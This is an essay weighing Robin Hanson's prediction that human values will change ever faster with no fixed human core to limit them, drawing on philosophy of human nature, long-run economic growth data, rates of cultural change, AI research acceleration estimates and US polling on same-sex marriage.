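# Will AI speed up change in human values and ways of thinking, and is there a fixed human core that limits it?

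## The claim, the replies and what would count as a fixed human core

In May 2023 the economist Robin Hanson predicted that human values and ways of thinking will change faster and faster and end up very different from today's, "without being much limited by some unmodifiable 'human core'". He expects this even if nobody builds advanced AI. He made the prediction in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a blog post that draws conclusions from a series of recorded conversations about the dangers of AI.

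Many people fear that AI systems will become powerful and will want things that people today would find worthless or horrible. Hanson thinks that human descendants would eventually want such things too, and he argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people who fear AI mostly fear change. His critics reply that human biology keeps human values within bounds, and that a machine's values need not stay within them. Who is right depends less on computers than on how far human values have already changed, what changed them, and whether anything limited the change.

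Hanson began the conversations partly because two groups of forecasters could not agree. Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, who studies prediction, had compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that long discussion failed to close the gap on AI, though it did more to narrow the gap on nuclear war, engineered disease and carbon emissions. So he invited more than a dozen people to talk, including the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

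He came to think that much of the disagreement is about humans. He found that the people who worry most about AI tend to expect human change to be slow, limited by some essence or core, and driven by good arguments. He attributes this to partiality, a loyalty to "us" against "them" that makes each side look more uniform than it is. Partiality might explain why people believe in a core, but it isn't evidence for or against one.

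In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz condensed three of the conversations into short dialogues. He warns that he edited and paraphrased them, so they are good evidence of the speakers' arguments but poor evidence of their wording.

### Four claims in one

Hanson's prediction, together with what he writes about reason just before it, contains four claims:

- Change in human values and ways of thinking will accelerate.
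- It would accelerate without AI.
- No fixed core will stop it anywhere near where people are now.
- Reason has had only a modest influence on past change, and will have no more in future.

Any one of these claims could be true while another is false. Values could change ever faster within a fixed range, as hemlines do. They could also change without limit, but too slowly to matter to anyone alive today. Hanson argues for acceleration by assuming that cultures change at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, which he expects to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. That assumption could hold even if biology set firm limits on how far values can change. He also gives no date for "eventually" in his claim about limits, so a few decades of little change could not easily refute it.

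Hanson answered the claim about reason by telling Mowshowitz that people mostly go along as their world changes and that argument is seldom the important force. Mowshowitz said that this was not true of him. One man's report about himself is weak evidence, but the role of argument matters because people may feel differently about a change that they could have been argued into. *Endorsement on reflection* is the approval that a person would give to a change after learning the facts and thinking it through. Mowshowitz, in Lantz's account, believes that most people of the past would on reflection endorse most modern values, and he offers the end of slavery as an example. Hanson answered with a list of changes that he thinks they would have hated: people no longer worship the old gods, defer to elders or honour the family line, and they are more promiscuous and more self-indulgent. We can't ask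 people of the distant past, so the nearest substitute is records of why people changed their minds.

### Values, styles of thought, and what AI could add

Here, a *value* is something that a person or group wants or approves of for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. A *cognitive style*, which Hanson calls "mental style", is a habitual way of thinking, such as sorting things by abstract category or by practical use. Either can change without the other, so a person can learn to reason in abstractions and still want the same things her grandmother wanted.

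*Value drift* is change in values over time that earlier holders did not choose and might not endorse. Hanson also has a narrower term, *cultural drift*, which is the subject of his interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). It means change in a culture's norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive. Harmful norms then spread because too few rival cultures remain to outcompete the cultures that adopt them, or because competition works too slowly.

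AI could speed up changes in values by making the economy change faster. If values follow technology and wealth, even an AI that only designs factories would change what people want. AI could also influence people directly. People who use a chatbot to write, study and get advice may pick up its phrasing, habits of argument or opinions. These two effects need different evidence, since a chatbot could influence its users even in a stagnant economy.

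The values that guide a civilisation could also change without any change in living humans, if AI systems come to have values of their own and do a growing share of the work and decision-making. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson expects early AIs to share many human values, because companies will build them to fill human jobs and to feel comfortable to people. He expects human and AI values to drift together while AIs remain a minority of the economy. Once AIs dominate it, he expects their values to keep drifting, with less human influence. He says much the same of *emulations* (or "ems"), hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that would think and act as the originals would.

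Hanson's world "without AI" still has new tools for changing people, and he names mind-reading, social media and genetic engineering. This makes "unmodifiable" a hard standard to meet, because a disposition might persist under every upbringing that any society has tried and still change when a gene is edited.

### Four things that "core" can mean

Loosely defined, the human core is a supposed set of values or dispositions that all normal humans share and culture cannot remove. People who argue about it have at least four different things in mind.

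The oldest is an *essence*: a set of properties that every human must have and that together are enough to make something human. The philosopher of biology David Hull attacked this idea in "On Human Nature" (1986). Grant Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, reduces Hull's argument to two premises, that the human species has no essence and that natures are essences, from which it follows that the human species has no nature. Support for the first premise comes from Darwin. An animal belongs to a species because of its place on the tree of descent, whatever its features. Ramsey compares this to a small round fruit growing on a pear branch, which is still a pear, though an odd one. Hull adds that traits shared by all members of a species and found in no other species are rare and temporary.

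If "core" means essence, Hanson is right, and few philosophers of science would disagree. A review of Maria Kronfeldner's *What's Left of Human Nature?* lists the idea of a common inner essence among the theses that biology since Darwin has given reason to reject. But this gives his argument very little support. A person with no love for her children would still be human, but it doesn't follow that a society could easily raise a generation of such people.

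Edouard Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's case against essences but defends a weaker, "nomological" notion of human nature as the properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. This is "core" in the sense of *traits that most humans share*. His examples include walking on two legs, care of children by both parents, fear at an unexpected noise, and the capacity to speak. He likens the list to the description of a bird in a field guide. Some people lack a listed trait, since speech requires exposure to language and brain damage can remove fear. Other animals may share these traits, humans may lose them in future, and nobody is at fault for lacking one.

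Machery also needs a way to keep learned beliefs off the list. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but each person learns it, and the belief is not a modified version of an older trait. Shame, however, probably developed from an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and great apes already had. Counting shame as part of human nature means denying that social learning alone explains why it is so common, but leaves open whether social learning could suppress it. So Machery's human nature may well exist, and Hanson could accept every item on the list without giving up his claim.

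Ramsey objects to the idea of a natural core under a cultural veneer, and to sorting traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. He thinks human nature consists in how traits appear within and across human lives. On that view, it is better to ask which lives and circumstances produce a value than whether the value is part of the core.

The remaining two meanings matter for the dispute with Hanson. A *hard limit* makes some values impossible for humans, so that no upbringing, law or reward would instil them. A *bias* only makes them rarer, harder to instil or less stable. Chili peppers show the difference. *How Plastic Are Values?*, another post by Hanson, takes the example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilies hot, acts directly on a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults now routinely eat chilies.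 Any evolved aversion to chilies is therefore not a hard limit, but it could still be a bias. One way to look for that bias would be to compare how much trouble parents take to teach children to eat chilies with how much they take over sugar.

A single lasting society of healthy people who lack a value would refute the claim that biology makes that value unavoidable. Finding the value in every society studied so far wouldn't prove the claim, because another society might lack it. Testing whether biology only biases people toward a value requires comparing societies to see how often the value appears, how much effort it takes to suppress, and whether it returns when the effort stops. Known societies also can't establish the upper limit of *plasticity*, meaning how widely values and ways of thinking can vary among people with the same biology. The variety that anthropologists have recorded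 sets a minimum, and the maximum could be slightly or far greater.

A biological bias could greatly restrict how far values drift, even without setting a fixed limit. Suppose that a society's average position on some value takes a random step of typical size 1 each generation, and that biology pulls it back by a tenth of its distance from a natural resting point. The typical distance from that point then levels off at about 2.3 steps. Without the pull, it reaches 10 steps after a hundred generations and keeps growing. If change speeds up so that each random step is three times as large, and the pull stays the same, the range triples too. But an economy that pushes the average one step in the same direction every generation will move it towards a new position 10 steps away and hold it there. So a bias can contain random drift and still yield to sustained pressure. Once the pressure ends, the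 average recovers only about half the distance in seven generations. Real values surely behave less neatly, but observers who expect a suppressed disposition to return at once may be looking too early.

### Grace, Garfinkel and the trouble with basic values

According to Lantz, Grace replied to Hanson that the values people hold as means change a great deal, while core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. For example, she is content for her taste in food to change, but she does not want to lose the more basic value of having food she likes. Hanson objected that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people now. Grace then suggested that an AI could have any values whereas humans could not, perhaps because they are a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson answered that the main lesson of anthropology is how plastic humans are.

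Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argues more cautiously that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and perhaps hard limits, and that AI systems need not have the same biases. This is harder to refute than a claim about fixed basic values, because a single society with unusual values does not count against it. It also allows for a lot of change. Garfinkel thinks values shifted considerably when people moved from foraging to farming, largely as a result of technological and economic change.

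An innate bias, rather than a fixed core, may be enough to make human values change differently from those of AI. Hanson told Aaronson that pessimists have to assume AI will wander out of reasonable bounds while human descendants with strange technology and strange cultures will not. Garfinkel's argument requires only a difference of degree. If two kinds of learner get the same schooling, but only one starts with a pull towards affection, play and status, they may turn out differently even if both are highly teachable.

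Hanson doubts that the difference is large. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would kill everyone. Hanson says their reasoning would condemn any descendants, including human ones, who change through training or selection. Some people answered that humans' desires are less pliable than those of AIs, and he replied that culture makes humans quite pliable. Others answered that AI would change faster. He replied that change without AI should also be fast, and that he is unsure why the number of years should matter rather than how much the creatures involved live through. None of these arguments measures pliability. Hanson also reports that most people who responded to *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* presumed that future humans would share far more of present values than AIs would, but could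 say little about why.

Hanson's most interesting answer concerns Grace's distinction between means and ends. She had given AIs that only want to make a profit as an example of a bad future. Hanson said that people already want profit. Grace replied that they want it as a means, and that what they really want is for others to like them. Hanson answered that people don't know whether they seek profit in order to be liked or seek to be liked in order to profit, or whether they want sex for the sake of babies or the reverse, and that the same is true of most of what they do. Grace agreed, but she still thought that a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would lack whatever it is she cares about.

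Both have a point. People can recognise a loss without being able to state the principle behind it, just as a speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the grammatical rule. But if people cannot tell which of their values are basic, Grace cannot be confident that happiness is. The same ignorance weakens Hanson's own evidence, because some of the historical changes he lists may be changes in means that left basic values unchanged.

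A partial test is whether people keep up a practice once it no longer brings about what it was supposed to. Mowshowitz argued that much ancient religion was a transaction and that a worshipper of Apollo would stop without regret once convinced that Apollo delivered nothing. Hanson replied that people seldom experience their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as serving a purpose. The test can mislead, because people may keep up a habit out of inertia for a generation or two after it stops being useful.

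### The ladder of abstraction

Even if everyone agreed on which values are basic, they could still disagree about how broadly to describe them. Hanson gave Grace the example of a person who likes a particular song. She might not mind if the song vanished, as long as people still liked hip hop. She might not mind losing hip hop either, as long as people still liked music. She might even accept the loss of music if people still enjoyed something similar that was complex, difficult and impressive, and that gave room for skill and expression. The table applies each description to three possible futures.

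| What she values | People forget the song | People drop hip hop but keep other music | People drop music and take up another demanding art |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This song | lost | lost | lost |
| Hip hop | survives | lost | lost |
| Music | survives | survives | lost |
| Something like music | survives | survives | survives |

Each column describes the same facts in more general or more specific terms, and in every future at least one of the descriptions still holds. For example, the worship of Apollo has almost ended, but people still wish for good harvests and good health. Someone who wants to show that human values are constant can therefore make the description more general until nothing seems to have changed, while someone who wants to show upheaval can make it more specific.

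Hanson complained that there is no principle for choosing a rung. Grace answered that one should choose what one actually values, since that is what one has a reason to preserve. Hanson's difficulty with this is that there may not always be a fact about what a person values. Economists infer a person's values from choices, by looking for a scale of better and worse outcomes that would make sense of those choices. The scale is fairly precise for choices similar to those people have actually made, and vague for very different ones. Few people have ever had to choose between music and a future art that replaces it.

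Describing values more abstractly also creates a problem for believers in a fixed human core. Humans are more likely to keep a value the more abstractly it is described, but the value then does less to separate them from machines. An AI could also value "something complex that rewards skill". Hanson himself is comfortable with abstract descriptions. He told Aaronson that laughter, love, anger, law and language exist for functional reasons, and that some version of each should therefore last. He reported that people then tell him they want the human versions. That demand is much more specific, and history gives the least reassurance about values described so specifically. A fair test requires setting the level of abstraction before looking at the evidence, and keeping to it.

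### What to ask of each case

Four questions make particular cases comparable. The first is what changed. The answer should identify whether it was a value, a cognitive style, or only a means to an old end, and at which rung of the ladder the change occurred. It should also distinguish people changing their minds from a change in who makes up the population. In *cohort replacement*, the average view shifts because older people die and younger people with other views take their place, so a country's views can change greatly even when hardly anyone has been persuaded.

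*How fast?* Decades, generations and millennia point to different causes, and acceleration needs at least two rates to compare.

Possible causes of a change in values include wealth, technology, law, contact with new people, competition between groups, and argument. The hard part is telling a cause from a justification people supplied afterwards.

A value may resist change because it is rooted in biology, but values can also last because churches, states or parents enforce them. In the extreme case, called *lock-in*, one set of values stays dominant for a very long time because something protects it from change. A value that weakens as soon as the enforcement stops was probably never part of a biological core. It would be better evidence for a core if people kept returning to a value that a determined community had tried to train out of them.

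## The long record of economic and cultural change

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that humans are culturally very plastic, that their cultures have roughly tracked technology and the economy for 100,000 years, and that economic change will become more than fifty times faster within about a century. Assuming culture keeps pace, he infers that people's descendants will probably soon hold very different values and beliefs, perhaps soon enough for people and their descendants to be alive at the same time and in conflict.

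At fifty times today's rate, culture would change as much in ten years as it now does in 500. That is more than it has changed since 1526, because by Hanson's own account it changed more slowly for most of that time. In the same post, he imagines a decade with a thousand years' worth of change, which would require a hundredfold increase. An increase of "more than fiftyfold" could be that large, but the figure gives no particular reason to expect it.

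Testing the claim about plasticity requires evidence of how upbringing and institutions can change people. We also have some of the numbers needed to test the claims about rates of change.

### Growth modes

Hanson studied the economic trend long before he wrote about AI and values. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) over two million years. He found that a few "modes" of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, describe the whole series well. His preferred version has three modes.

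| Mode | Time for world product to double | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Nobody has observed the world economy doubling every 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, which he took to mean that the world was halfway through a slow transition from farming to industry. He also fitted a simpler version of his model that adds four modes together. In that version, the industry mode doubles every 15 years, and an unnamed mode that doubles every 58 years comes between farming and industry.

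Hanson then asked what would happen if the next transition resembled the earlier ones. His preferred version gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the abstract of the final paper describes one "measured in days, not years". His alternative, the four-mode version, gives a much wider range, with extrapolations of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The last two fall well short of a fiftyfold speed-up. Starting from 15 years, a doubling time of one year is a fifteenfold speed-up, and four years is less than a fourfold one.

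The data are thin. Hanson had 54 estimates of world product, only two of them from before 10,000 BC, so his doubling time for the hunting era depends heavily on those two. For most of the record, economists estimate production from population, because people lived close to subsistence and more output mainly meant more people. One modeller in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* conceded that, with data this bad, fancy mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument.

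Hanson tested his curves on the twentieth century using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. The preferred version also implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it doubled between 2000 and 2019. That 19-year doubling is slower than the curve implies, and slower than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from.

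### Has culture kept pace with the economy?

If cultural change had sped up as much as economic growth, it would have become a couple of hundred times faster with farming and about sixty times faster again since then. Nobody has measured values over such a long period, and the closest evidence we have is measurements of objects.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared how fast human technology and animal bodies change. He collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts from the archaeological literature, including arrowhead length, pot thickness, clay pipe stem diameter and pit house depth. He also took 503 rates of change in the measurements of living and fossil animals from biology. He expressed both in darwins, a unit of proportional change per million years. The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187.

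Those averages mean little by themselves, because in both groups the measured rate falls as the time between the two measurements grows. Suppose the usual length of an arrowhead moves up or down by 1 unit each year at random. After one year the typical net change is 1 unit. After a hundred years many of the steps have cancelled out, and the typical net change is 10 units, the square root of a hundred. Dividing by time gives a rate of 1 unit a year over the short interval and 0.1 over the long one. An archaeologist who could date recent arrowheads to the year, but ancient ones only to the century, would therefore measure a rate ten times higher for the recent ones, even though the pace of change had stayed the same.

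Measurement errors make this worse. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, show that errors of constant size make rates appear higher the shorter the time over which they are measured. An error of 1 unit adds 1 unit a year to a rate measured over a year, but only 0.01 units a year to a rate measured over a century.

The table shows how much the interval matters for different kinds of change. The rows for artefacts and animals follow from the lines Perreault fitted to his data.

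| Kind of change | Net change after 100 years, if it is 1 after one year | Measured rate over 100 years, if it is 1 over one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady movement in one direction | 100 | 1 |
| Random walk | 10 | 0.1 |
| Artefacts (Perreault) | 6.3 | 0.063 |
| Animal bodies (Perreault) | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Error or fluctuation around a fixed level | 1 | 0.01 |

Over time, the dimensions of artefacts change a little less than they would in a random walk. A typical dimension changes by 2.2% in a year and by 42% in a thousand years. If every year's 2.2% change had been an increase, the dimension would have become billions of times as large after a thousand years.

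A fair comparison measures change over equal intervals. Perreault did this and found that artefacts change about 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. In *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, biologists recommend another remedy, measuring a rate as the variance of change per unit of time. In the arrowhead example, 1² divided by 1 year and 10² divided by 100 years both give 1, so the false acceleration disappears. Comparisons between yearly opinion polls and historians' reconstructions of medieval attitudes need a correction of this kind.

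Perreault's figures also allow a rough check on whether cultural change tracks economic growth. Before any correction for the interval between measurements, artefacts from a hundred times further back in time typically changed about a third as fast. Part of that difference arises because older remains tend to have longer gaps between them, and rates measured over longer gaps come out lower. A rise of at most threefold is hard to reconcile with an economic growth rate that rose about sixtyfold between the farming era and the present.

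It doesn't settle the matter, though, because the width of an arrowhead can only change so much, while an economy can add whole new kinds of goods. Perreault also points out that archaeologists often cannot tell very fast cultural change from the arrival of a new population, so his sample probably leaves out the fastest changes. On the other hand, *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that gradual change may leave so few traces that it looks like a sudden jump.

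The random walk also matters for Hanson's conclusion. If values changed steadily in one direction, 500 years' worth of change in a decade would carry people fifty times as far as an ordinary decade does. If values followed a random walk, people would pass through many fashions, but many of these would cancel out, and they would end up only about seven times as far from where they began. So the fear of unrecognisable descendants depends partly on whether something keeps pushing values in one direction, which the rate of change alone cannot show.

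### Songs, cars and novels

Archaeological objects are old, and modern culture might behave differently. Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues tested this in *The pace of modern culture* (2020). According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used four sets of data:

- 17,094 songs that entered the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010
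- 2,210 models of car sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010
- 2,203 novels from the years 1840 to 1890 (American, Irish and English)
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008

The team tracked scores of traits in each set, including loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the theme of grief in novels. They compared the rates of change with those of well-studied wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Biologists had chosen these animals because they hoped to see evolution within decades. Modern culture changed at about the same pace as the animals, and Leroi told the magazine that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same."

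Perreault, whose work this seems to contradict, disputes the comparison more than the measurements. He told Inside Science (*Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?*, 2020) that the animals have generations of about a year, so a culture that changes as fast as they do is still changing much faster than a species with human-length generations would. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural traits he studied change faster than human biology. He also admitted that he had no data on computers or mobile phones, which would almost certainly have shown very fast change. A test of whether culture tracks technology would most need to include those goods.

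Lambert and colleagues attribute the lack of long-term change in much of modern culture to "the action of some constraining force", as quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly*. They suggest that people like things that are new, but not too new. When charts have gone without guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh and musicians copy it, until listeners tire of it again.

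A taste for the moderately familiar could well be part of human nature. But what people find familiar can change, so a culture's values could shift a very long way in small, comfortable steps while the taste itself stayed the same. The taste therefore slows change, but it is poor evidence for a core that limits how far values can go.

Some measurements do suggest acceleration. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) finds that records have been moving through the charts faster, and suggests that political opinion may be changing faster too. This is compatible with what Lambert's team found, since hits can replace one another faster while the sound of popular music hardly changes. It is unclear which of these counts as cultural change. In *You say you found a revolution*, Underwood, Long and colleagues doubt that people mean the stylistic distance between songs when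 they talk about cultural change.

Arrowheads and songs are not values, and Perreault says it is unclear whether his results extend to social norms or institutions. Norms might change faster than objects, because changing them doesn't require retooling a workshop. They might also change more slowly, because neighbours punish those who break them and because some attitudes shift mainly as one generation replaces another. That replacement cannot happen fifty times faster while people live as long as they do. The claim that values track the economy is a plausible conjecture about a few great transitions, such as the one to farming, but no good measurements support it as a claim about rates of change.

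### Will growth speed up fiftyfold?

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, analyzes the long record of growth with more careful statistics than Hanson did. In the simplest form of his model, the growth rate of the world economy is proportional to the economy's size raised to a power *B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. He estimates *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so an economy ten times as large would grow about three and a half times as fast. The usual explanation is that more people and more wealth produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

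Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's median date is 2047, though he does not believe output will become infinite then. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year.

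The upward bend does not appear in the recent past either. American output per person has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, while American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If values track the economy, American values should be changing no faster now than they did two hundred years ago. Many people would find that surprising, but the geographer Danny Dorling (2020), in *The Pace of Change*, disputes the popular claim that change has never been so fast.

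Economists disagree about future growth. A report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving finds that economic growth per person in the most advanced economies has been about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. But it gives reasons why AI could still produce "explosive" growth, defined as more than 30% a year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, doubt that even steady exponential growth is normal. They find that productivity (strictly, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain) tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that it is unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent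 stagnation.

Hanson's premise is more extreme than any of this. Growth of 30% a year would be about seven times the pace of 2000 to 2019, while Hanson assumes a fiftyfold rise in the growth rate. The world economy would then double every four and a half months and grow about sixfold in a year. Those figures are in calendar time, which might mean little to minds that ran faster than human brains.

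He maintains that change in values would speed up even without AI, and this is where the premise looks weakest. His growth paper names two candidates for a faster mode of growth: an economy in which computers replace most human labour, and mature nanotechnology. Without thinking machines, the case for a fiftyfold rise rests mostly on a pattern in two earlier transitions, and more than a century of steady growth counts against it. The case is better if machines can think, because they could supply new ideas now that rising wealth no longer keeps adding people to have them.

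### Is AI already speeding things up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI research has begun to feed on itself. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Better algorithms make more capable systems, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the product of three quantities:

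- how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort
- how much effective research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. If it is below 1, improvement slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and this puts the third quantity at about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

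The best available figure is lower, at 9% a point. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% for each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, so the true figure is probably lower still. They also think the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold could be close, but the calculation is rough, so the estimate of where it lies could be wrong.

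Forecasts vary widely too. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. The second event would not necessarily cause the first. Even fully automated research could slow down if good ideas become harder to find, if experiments need more chips than are available, or if local opposition stops data centres. Such opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

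Faster AI progress would not necessarily spread to the rest of the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a *narrow* acceleration, in tasks such as coding and mathematics where a computer can easily check the answer, from a *broad* one that raises output generally. They think the narrow kind is more likely in the near term. So far the wider effects are small. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

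Executives are not especially good at predicting technological revolutions, and farmers surveyed in 1750 would probably not have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. Still, the difference between narrow and broad acceleration matters a great deal for Hanson's argument, because he expects values to follow the way people live and work. A machine that doubled the number of known theorems every month would change people's lives and work very little until somebody found a use for the theorems.

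## Attitudes to homosexuality since the 1980s

American opinion on homosexuality is better evidence about values than arrowheads or pop songs, because pollsters have asked representative samples of adults the same questions about right and wrong for decades. But the change in their answers is one of the fastest shifts of opinion on record, so it is a poor guide to how quickly values usually change.

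The longest series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed American adults since 1972. Keleher and Smith report that between 1973 and 1991, 70 to 78% of respondents thought sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. By 2004 the figure was 57%. The GSS first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988 and did not ask again until 2004 (Burge, 2019). The polling company Gallup started its series in 1996, and Fortune (2026) reported the latest results. The two surveys word their questions differently, so their columns are not directly comparable.

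| Year | Support for same-sex marriage, GSS | Support for same-sex marriage, Gallup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 12.4% | – |
| 1996 | – | 27% |
| 2004 | 29.6% | – |
| 2010 | 46.4% | – |
| 2022 and 2023 | – | 71% |
| 2026 | – | 65% |

In the GSS, support grew by about 1.1 points a year up to 2004 and by 2.8 points a year after that. Part of this acceleration is to be expected, because support for a view usually grows by fewer points a year while few people hold it. But the odds of support also rose faster after 2004. They tripled in the first sixteen years and doubled in the next six. Views on other moral questions changed much less. Burge finds that support for banning pornography fell by 13 points in 45 years, and support for abortion on demand rose from 36% to about 50%.

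The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that values keep pace with the economy. American output per person grew at much the same rate throughout, while opinion on homosexuality barely moved for eighteen years, then became far more accepting, and has lately slipped back. Growing wealth may have made the change possible, but it can't explain its timing.

### New people or changed minds

Cohort replacement can move a country's average opinion only at a limited speed. Suppose 2% of adults die each year, the same number of young people come of age, and the newcomers are 40 points more favourable than the people they replace. The average then rises by 2% of 40, or 0.8 points a year. If it rises faster, some people must have changed their minds, or at least the answers they give in surveys.

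Both assumptions are reasonable, though turnover of 2% a year is slightly high. At that rate the adult population is renewed in fifty years, and most Americans live longer than that after turning eighteen. For the 40 points, The Society Pages gives Pew Research Center polling figures for people born between 1928 and 1945 (the "Silent Generation") and people born after 1980 ("Millennials"). The gap between them was 34 points in 2003 and 39 points in 2013.

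Gallup's figure rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or 1.7 points a year, which is twice the rate that generational replacement alone could produce. Between 2004 and 2010, the GSS figure rose three and a half times as fast as replacement allows. Both increases imply that many adults changed their minds.

An imaginary country with only those two generations illustrates how to split a change into its two parts. The support figures come from Pew, but the population shares are invented.

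| | 2003 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support in the Silent Generation | 17% | 31% |
| Support among Millennials | 51% | 70% |
| Millennials' share of adults | 40% | 60% |
| Average support | 30.6% | 54.4% |

Average support rises by 23.8 points over the decade. Millennials' share of the population grows by 20 percentage points, and they are on average 36.5 points more favourable than the older generation, so generational replacement accounts for 7.3 points of the rise. The other 16.5 points come from change within the generations. Support rises by 14 points in one generation and 19 in the other, which averages to 16.5 because the two are the same size on average over the decade.

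Sociologists do the same for every year of birth at once, with a method that Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. They fit a straight-line relation between people's answers and both the year of the survey and the person's year of birth. To get the change within cohorts, they multiply the effect of survey year by the number of years elapsed. To get the change due to replacement, they multiply the effect of birth year by the rise in the average birth year.

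Dawn Baunach decomposed the GSS figures on same-sex marriage in 2011 and 2012 and attributed only about a third of the change to cohort replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that researchers have found the same pattern across age, sex, education and religion, with much more of the change occurring within cohorts than through replacement. Members of a cohort also grow older together, so the effects of ageing could be mistaken for a change in the times. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) separates the effects of age, period and cohort in GSS data from 13,483 adults and also attributes the rise mainly to the period, meaning a change that affected people of all ages.

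Lee and Mutz (2018) observed that scholars knew a lot about who supported same-sex marriage but very little about what had changed people's minds. In 2013, Pew asked people who had come to support it why they had changed their views. About a third said that they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said that they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. People are not very reliable judges of what caused their own opinions, but the answers suggest that knowing someone gay mattered at least as much as argument.

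Kranjac and Wagmiller mention two other likely causes. Campaigners recast a religious question as one of civil rights, and in experiments this kind of appeal increased support. States also began to legalise same-sex marriage, and attitudes there mostly became more tolerant. But where local attempts at legalisation had failed, some residents became more hostile after the federal government imposed it.

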